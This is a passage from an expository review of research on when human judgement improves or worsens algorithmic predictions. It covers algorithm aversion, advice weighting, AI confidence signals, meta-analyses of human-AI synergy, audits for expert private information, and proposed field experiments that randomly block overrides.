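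Suppose an algorithm always misses by 9 points, while a person misses by 1 point half of the time and by 20 the other half. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 9 compared with 10.5. But if people's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it averages 3 for the algorithm and about 2.7 for the person, so they will prefer the person. In a predictable task, this preference doesn't arise because a good algorithm is often almost exactly right. In a noisy task, the best prediction is often near the average and rarely matches the outcome exactly.

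The participants chose whichever method they thought more likely to give a near-perfect answer, and preferred methods whose performance varied more. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains that this may be a willingness to gamble on exceptional accuracy more than a dislike of algorithms. The gamble would be sensible in a contest where only the closest guess wins a prize, but an investor or a hospital usually has to suffer the consequences of large errors as well.

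If professionals share this preference, they will tend to replace models with their own judgement in the fields where it helps least. That would make human intervention more harmful in noisy fields even if people there knew just as much as people in other fields. However, the studies measured which method people chose, so they don't show how accurately people would adjust a model they had agreed to use.

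### Letting people make limited adjustments

Giving people a little control over a model's predictions can make them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict 20 high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They told participants that a statistical model using the same facts was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

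One group of participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own, and only 32 percent chose the model. In a second group, which could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. In a third, which could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did. A fourth group received the forecasts and could use them as they liked. All three groups that could change the forecasts were more accurate and earned larger bonuses than the group that couldn't.

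Those gains don't show that the adjustments improved the model's forecasts. The participants had no facts that the model lacked, and they could do better than people who ignored the model without making its forecasts more accurate. People who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 4.7 on average. If those changes were unrelated to the model's errors, they would have raised its mean squared error by roughly 7 percent. People who didn't see the model's forecasts gave forecasts 18.7 percentiles away from the model's, which on the same assumption would more than double the squared error. Persuading people to use the model and adjust its forecasts slightly is therefore a large improvement, although leaving the forecasts alone would be better still.

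In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. In another, people who could make adjustments didn't lose confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, and limited adjustments gave better results over time than unlimited ones. A firm whose staff would otherwise ignore a model could use such a limit to get most of the model's benefit. If the staff have strong private information, the limit becomes harmful, since it would stop a planner from subtracting a cancelled order for 500 coats.

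### Averaging when private information should decide

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested what people do when they sometimes know more than the algorithm. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with much the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. The researchers call this *naïve advice weighting* and found that it raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

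To see why a constant weight is harmful, suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A planner has no extra information about the first but guesses 80. For the second, the planner predicts 160 because an advertisement the algorithm has no record of will add 60 sales. Averaging the two predictions for each product gives 90 and 130. No single weight can produce the better predictions of 100 and 160, which require ignoring the planner in the first case and accepting the full change in the second. This is probably one reason halving all the sales planners' changes worked less well than weighting increases and reductions separately.

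In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25 percent, presumably because people could see which of their own facts the algorithm did not already have. In a third, the researchers discouraged participants from averaging and asked them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information. This reduced error by 34 percent. Radiologists who treated an AI prediction as separate from their own reading of the same X-ray made a related mistake, since they also failed to work out which evidence was new.

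These results suggest that private information is not enough if people can't tell when they have it. In this task, the experimenters decided what was private and made sure it was relevant, whereas a merchant listening to a supplier has to judge whether the information is private and whether it is relevant.

### A model that signals its own mistakes

People could also decide when to overrule a model if they knew which of its answers were likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied how well an AI assistant's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, while keeping its accuracy fixed. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct answer. Each person did this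 100 times.

In four of the five groups, the assistant was right 66 percent of the time, but the groups differed in how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The confidence was useless at 50 percent and almost always revealed mistakes at 99 percent. In the fifth group, the assistant was right only 55 percent of the time, but its confidence was equally informative.

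They also derived a formula for how accurate a person could be by following the assistant whenever it was more likely to be right:

combined accuracy = h × [m × Φ(r) + (1 − m) × Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(m)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2

In the formula, h is the person's own accuracy, m is the assistant's, and d is the gap between the assistant's typical confidence in right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. Logit is the logarithm of the odds, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The first part of the formula covers cases where the person keeps their own answer because the assistant's confidence is too low. The second covers cases where the person follows the assistant and it is right. The last column of the table applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

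| Assistant's accuracy | How well its confidence separated right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did about as well as the assistant alone when its confidence was uninformative, and beat it by 12 points when its confidence was highly informative, which is clear synergy. The weaker assistant with informative confidence also helped people more than the first three assistants did, although it was 11 points less accurate. Each group had only 21 to 23 members, so the small differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, but the overall trend is strong.

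The participants came close to the formula in every group. They could in principle have exceeded it, because it treats all of a person's answers as equally reliable, whereas people can tell that some of their guesses are better than others. They still used the assistant much more effectively than the radiologists used CheXpert. They had the advantage of learning the correct answer after every attempt. They also benefited because the experimenters set the assistant's accuracy artificially, so its mistakes probably had little to do with theirs. By contrast, a radiologist and an AI system that read the same image may miss the same faint shadow.

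Developers may rarely have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between the two. Informative confidence also makes it easier to remove people from some decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy let the AI system decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction in those cases added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work. People gave the AI system's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy.

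### What the participants did not face

Some cue-learning experiments vary noise, some vary feedback, and a few vary both. Karelaia and Hogarth's collection includes a 1976 experiment by Schmitt, Coyle and King on feedback and task predictability. But participants in these experiments predict without a model's help. Dietvorst and Bharti varied noise and measured whether people chose a model. Lim and O'Connor, whose experiment Fildes and colleagues describe, showed people whether their adjustments were helping. Li and Steyvers gave every group the same feedback and varied how predictable the assistant's mistakes were. None of these experiments shows how noise and feedback together affect the accuracy of people who adjust a model's predictions.

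Most participants were also beginners. Novices supplied the data for 200 of the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth studied, and experts for 27. A hundred rounds in an afternoon is far less practice than the ten years Klein's fire commanders spent learning their work. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill include long practice, so experiments this short can't test them properly.

The laboratory tasks may also have made learning harder because most of them had unrelated cues. Real cues tend to overlap, as they did in all the field tasks, so someone who misses one can use another. For example, a patient with a fever may also have a fast pulse. Where cues overlapped strongly, people who had a chance to learn scored 0.83 on matching and consistency combined, compared with 0.46 for those who had none. Where cues were unrelated, the two groups scored about the same. The result for strongly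 overlapping cues comes from only 25 environments, but it suggests that the typical experiment may understate how much people learn at work.

In other respects, learning is easier in these experiments than in most jobs. The rule stays the same throughout, and participants who receive outcomes receive every one immediately. A judge can learn only from the defendants who were released, and an investor has to learn from patterns that fade as other people discover them. An experimenter could reproduce the judge's situation by hiding some outcomes, and the investor's by changing the rule's weights halfway through.

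## What separates the cases, and tests that could show why

Finance is the noisiest of the six fields and chess is the most regular, but they also differ in almost everything else that might matter. In the table, (m) marks what researchers measured or recorded, and (j) marks a judgement based on how the work is done.

| Field | Predictability | Person's feedback | Model's data | Private information | More accurate alone | Person with model |
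|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (share prices) | Very low: under 2% of monthly market variation (m) | Complete, but takes decades to interpret (j) | A few hundred thousand monthly share returns (m) | Little for analysts, more for lenders (j) | Model, narrowly (m) | Synergy when a formula used analysts' forecasts (m) |
| Courts and hiring | Low to moderate (j) | One-sided (j) | Many cases, but outcomes only for people released or hired (m) | Some (j) | Model, in bail simulations (m) | Most judges' overrides worse than the score in one city; judges better than it in one trial (m) |
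| Sales forecasting | Moderate, varies by product (j) | Frequent, but rarely about the model's errors (m) | Each product's own sales, often a short record (j) | Promotions, lost orders, news from suppliers (j) | Rarely measured | Gains from reductions and on new products, losses from many increases (m) |
| Weather | High for tomorrow, lower for next week (m) | Complete within hours or days (j) | Decades of observations (j) | The latest observations (j) | Rarely measured, since forecasters use models | Better than most single models, rarely better than the best alternative (m) |
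| Medical imaging | High, but experts dispute some answers (j) | Slow and mostly one-sided (j) | Hundreds of thousands of images or more (m) | The patient's history (m) | AI for chest X-rays, mixed elsewhere (m) | Augmentation in screening; synergy in three of seven sets of decisions (m) |
| Chess and Go | Very high: the rules leave nothing to chance (j) | A clear result from every game (m) | Unlimited self-play (j) | None on the board (j) | Engine, by a wide margin (m) | Small lead over engines in 2007–08, gone by 2013 (m) |

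Predictability is the least certain column, because a model's accuracy only sets a minimum.

Analysts' forecasts improved a share-price model, while chess players can correct very little in the play of modern engines. Noise alone can't explain this, because human judgement would then add least in finance, where outcomes are noisiest, and most in chess. Noise may still reduce what people can add, since the cases differ in other ways. The engines are far stronger than the players, whereas the share-price model barely beat the analysts, and the amount of data and the speed of feedback also differ.

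Better measurements of the same six fields wouldn't solve this. The table has five features that might explain its last column. A formula with a weight for each feature and a constant has six numbers to set, so it could match almost any six results exactly, including invented ones. Comparing cases within a field, such as new car parts with old ones or lenders with share traders, is more informative, but even there at least two features usually change together.

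### What the meta-analyses can show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

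Across 370 effect sizes, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result reversed when people did better alone than the AI system: the combination then beat both by 0.46. When the AI system did better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks with the same design show the difference. The AI system was right 73 percent of the time in both. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with help, so they would have done better to copy the AI system's answers.

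Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI system. That may be true, but part of the reversal comes from a change in the comparison. Synergy means beating whichever is better, people alone or the AI system alone, and augmentation means beating people alone, so the two are the same when people are better. Compared with people alone, the combination gained more when the AI system was stronger than people (0.74) than when it was weaker (0.46), but it still did worse than the stronger AI systems did alone.

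The meta-analysis can't show whether noise or feedback matters. The researchers coded 11 features of each experiment, including the type of task and whether the AI system explained its answers. They did not code how predictable the outcome was, whether participants learned the right answers, or whether they had private information.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers to see which gave participants feedback. Only 10 gave them the right answers, and none varied this experimentally. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials and no practice. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

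The gap was larger when the AI system explained its answers. In those cases, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. However, only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and researchers may have given feedback mainly in tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

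A newer synthesis is much larger but less relevant to statistical models, because it covers experiments on generative AI and excludes simple predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code the experiments, and their October run has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes included a test of AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers warn that such experiments also differ in other ways. Their own checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

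It is unclear whether the losses are shrinking over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the older meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23, but the average loss is larger in the newer meta-analysis.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on how the value of people's adjustments would change if an experimenter changed one feature of a task and kept the rest the same.

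| Explanation | More noise | Better feedback | More private information | Person more accurate relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise misleads people | Adjustments get worse | Little change while noise stays high | Some gain, partly lost to false patterns | Little change |
| People lack feedback | Worse only because learning is slower | Adjustments improve with practice | Gain grows as people learn its value | Little change |
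| Private information decides | No change | Less harm, but no synergy without information | Adjustments improve | No change |
| Relative skill decides | No change if the gap stays the same | Gain only if people's own accuracy rises | Gain only if people's own accuracy rises | Losses turn into gains |

If the scarce-data explanation is right, more noise should make adjustments more useful when the model learned from a few dozen cases. With many thousands, it should make little difference.

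These predictions are about the absolute reduction in mean squared error. If a planner's changes reduce the error by 100, that is 25 percent of an error of 400 but only 1 percent of an error of 10,000. Percentages would make the planner look less useful in the noisier task, even if the planner knew and did the same things in both.

Relative skill is hard to change on its own. Hiding a fact from the model makes it less accurate, but also turns that fact into private information for anyone who can see it. Teaching people the right weights for the facts the model already uses is cleaner, because it improves their predictions without giving them information the model lacks.

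### Testing for information that the model lacks

In an experiment, the researcher decides who has private information. At work, researchers have to detect it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan, Devavrat Shah and three colleagues at Yale's medical school test the hypothesis that, among cases with identical records, an expert's predictions have no relation to the outcomes. A researcher

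1. pairs up cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible;
2. tosses a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the expert's two predictions;
3. repeats the coin tosses to make, say, 1,000 shuffled datasets;
4. counts how often the shuffled predictions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

One test is to shuffle the expert's predictions between cases with identical records. If the expert used only the records, the real predictions should be about as accurate as the shuffled ones. If hardly any shuffle is as accurate as the real predictions, the expert probably used information that wasn't in the records.

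The team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to hospital with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency physicians decided whom to admit. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin level. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

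The physicians were very cautious. They admitted 86 percent of patients, though only about 42 percent had a bad outcome, so 55 percent of their decisions were right. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have been right 66 percent of the time and caught 97 percent of the bad outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99 percent.

Yet the physicians passed the test easily (p < 0.001). In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A physician might have known, for example, that a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

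Admission may also have helped cause the outcome it seemed to predict, since a patient already in hospital is more likely to receive an urgent procedure. The researchers point out that a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and that they also counted patients who went home and came back. Each of these facts reduces the problem without removing it.

As records become more detailed, fewer of them are identical. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, most with only a handful of people. They therefore also grouped patients whom a chosen type of model could not usefully tell apart, even if their records differed. For small decision trees, seven groups were enough. The physicians still added information that such trees could not provide, though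 a more complex model might have found it in the records.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, show how a formula could use this information. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that a straight-line formula fitted to the expert's predictions within such a group reduces the mean squared error, compared with any model of the chosen type, by at least

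4c² − 2α

Here c is the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes within the group, and α is the largest absolute covariance between any model's predictions and those outcomes. If c is 0.1 and α is 0.005, the error falls by at least 0.03.

They tried the grouping on 500 chest X-rays that three radiologists and eight algorithms had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, neither side was clearly more accurate. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, and among these the radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48 percent of the healthy patients while missing 7 to 27 percent of the real cases. The radiologists saw only the images, so any advantage came from reading some of them better, not from private information. Five other radiologists decided the correct answers by majority vote, so part of the advantage may just be radiologists agreeing with each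 other.

### Having information and using it well

The emergency physicians passed the test but still made less accurate decisions than a simple cut-off. Alur and colleagues found something similar when people judged from photographs whether a group had escaped from a puzzle room. The most accurate of four sets of participants was right 67.3 percent of the time, and a model was right 72.2 percent of the time. Yet among photographs that the model rated alike, people's guesses helped to predict the outcome.

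A researcher therefore needs to check separately whether a formula can improve the model by using the expert's predictions, and whether the expert can improve it by adjusting its output. Stock analysts' forecasts improved a formula, but we don't know whether the analysts could have improved it as much themselves. Merchants at a spare-parts chain improved the sales forecasts they adjusted, but in the earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants who overrode the software's stocking decisions reduced profits overall.

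Failing the test is weaker evidence against an expert when outcomes are noisy. Suppose that, among cases with identical records, an expert's predictions correlate at 0.05 with the outcomes. The test would need about 3,100 matched pairs, or 6,200 cases, to have a good chance of detecting this. Someone who makes one share forecast a month could never make that many.

When experts act on cases as well as predict them, more records don't solve the problem. *Discretion in the Loop* proves that observational records alone cannot show that college advisers targeted their help expertly. Advisers logged 5,269 meetings, and five kinds of help passed the test. But to separate good targeting from other reasons for a student's success, researchers would have to assign some of the help at random.

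### An experiment with eight groups

An experiment with eight groups could vary noise, feedback and private information independently. Everyone would see a model's sales forecasts and could change them. The random part of sales would have a standard deviation of 10 units in four groups and 40 in the other four. At each noise level, half of the participants would see the actual sales and whether their change had helped, and the other half would see neither. Half of the people in each condition would also hear about promotions that the model had no record of.

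This experiment can be a practical size despite the noise, because the experimenter invents the sales and so knows their predictable part. Participants can see noisy results while the experimenter scores their changes against the predictable part alone. If scores vary about equally in every group, 128 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the noisier and quieter conditions. Detecting whether feedback changes the effect of noise by half a standard deviation would take about 512 participants.

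To test the scarce-data explanation, the experimenter could also give some people a model fitted to 30 past weeks and others one fitted to 3,000. Asking everyone for some forecasts without the model would measure relative skill. An afternoon is too short for people to become experts, so participants should return over several weeks or months.

### Letting a random half of overrides take effect

A company can test whether experienced staff improve on its model by recording every override and letting a random half take effect. The company can then see, from the overrides it blocked, how the model's choice turned out when the person disagreed. Kesavan and Kushwaha did something similar when they randomly chose which stores would follow the car-parts merchants.

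*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where most of the researchers worked. An algorithm sets discounts, and managers can increase them. In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocking managers' interventions raised profits, but the researchers included only interventions that the company's own measure predicted would do relatively badly.

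The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and every kind of intervention. Blocking all interventions reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The interventions that the measure predicted would do well had raised profits. A company could therefore use such a measure to block the interventions it predicts will fail and keep the rest.

Zalando's managers may know about fashion trends that the algorithm has no data on, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it. An intervention could therefore be based on good information and still set the wrong discount for some countries. To tell the explanations apart, a company would also need to record the reason for each override, how erratic the product's sales were, and how much sales history the model had.

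If a court blocked some harsh overrides, it would see how defendants behave when released against a judge's wishes. Such releases carry a risk, so the court could include only low-risk defendants. It could also let every lenient override stand, because jailing people at random would be indefensible. Suppose 10 percent of low-risk defendants usually misbehave, and the court wants to know whether the rate is 15 percent among those its judges wanted to jail. It would have to release about 320 of them. If the court blocked half of all harsh overrides, the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city could supply that many cases in about seven months. One judge would need about 37 years, so the court could learn whether overrides helped in general but not which judges made good ones.

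Share traders don't need to block any overrides, because they can see how the rejected shares performed, but noise in the returns makes any gain from overriding hard to detect. Suppose replacing one of the model's shares gains an average of 0.2 percentage points a month, and the difference between the two shares' returns has a standard deviation of 14 points. Detecting the gain would take about 38,000 independent overrides, or 640 years at five a month. Combining many managers' records would help less than it seems, because their bets often rise and fall together.

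Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can measure synergy only once they know the outcomes, and that they understand little about whether it lasts as people learn and AI systems change. A company could keep blocking a small random share of overrides to check whether the rest still help.

### The same forecasters at different ranges

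Comparing one profession's forecasts at several ranges could help isolate the effect of noise, which rises with range while the people and much of their training stay the same. Weather forecasters are good candidates, but their newest observations also become less useful at longer range. To remove this second difference, a weather service could run practice forecasts in which it withholds every observation that arrived after the model started running. The remaining differences between ranges would then better measure the effect of noise.

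Another option is to compare only three-day forecasts. The weather is usually more predictable when many runs of a model agree than when they differ widely. A weather service could check whether forecasters' changes help less on the less predictable days.

Suppose forecasters make changes of about 1 degree that are exactly the right size on average. Detecting the benefit takes roughly 270 independent forecasts if the standard deviation of the model's errors is 3 degrees, and roughly 1,100 if it is 6. Temperature records could provide that many within a few years, but hurricane records could not because each season has too few separate storms.

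### Giving some people better feedback

A firm could send a random half of its sales planners a monthly record of the software's forecasts, the planners' changes to them and the actual sales. It could then compare the two groups' later changes.

If the planners with records did less harm, it might just be because they changed fewer forecasts. The firm should therefore check whether the changes they still made had improved. If feedback had taught them when to distrust the software, they would drop mostly bad changes and keep the good ones.

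The firm would need results from many planners, not just many results from a few, because planners differ from one another. It would need about 128 planners to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation if it didn't use their earlier records. If colleagues shared their records, the firm would have to assign whole teams at random and would need more people.

This test is impractical for monthly stock market forecasts, however many investors take part. After five years, each investor would have only 60 results, but it takes more than 400 to detect even the best models' correlation. If the investors failed to improve, that could be because their records contained too little information, rather than because people learn badly from feedback. Gamblers on horse races would be better participants because they get results much faster.

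### Results that would count against each explanation

The table applies only if each study is large enough to detect a difference that matters. For the column on overrides, people also need to record their own prediction before they see the model's.

| Explanation | Eight-group experiment | Random half of overrides | Different forecast ranges | New feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise misleads people | Adjustments are equally good at both noise levels | Overrides work as well for erratic products as for steady ones | With equal information, changes help as much at long range | Planners of erratic products improve as much as planners of steady ones |
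| People lack feedback | Feedback makes no difference, even with little noise and long practice | Overrides are no better where staff get clear records of their errors | Not a test, unless the service also varies feedback | Planners with records do no better after enough results to learn from |
| Private information decides | People told about promotions do no better than the rest | Overrides based on facts the model lacks do no better than others | Forecasters do just as well without the newest observations | Planners with no extra facts learn to beat a model that already uses its data well |
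| Relative skill decides | People who predict worse than the model still improve it | Overrides help even where people alone are less accurate | Forecasters improve a model that beats them at that range | Adjustments start to beat the model while planners' own forecasts remain less accurate |
| Scarce data decides | Adjustments help no more with the model fitted to 30 weeks | Overrides help no more on new products than on old ones | Not a test, if the model has the same data at every range | Not a test, unless the firm also varies the model's data |

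More than one explanation could be right. For example, noise might mislead people who have only a vague impression but not those who know about a cancelled order. The eight-group experiment could detect this, because it would measure the effect of noise separately for people with and without private information.
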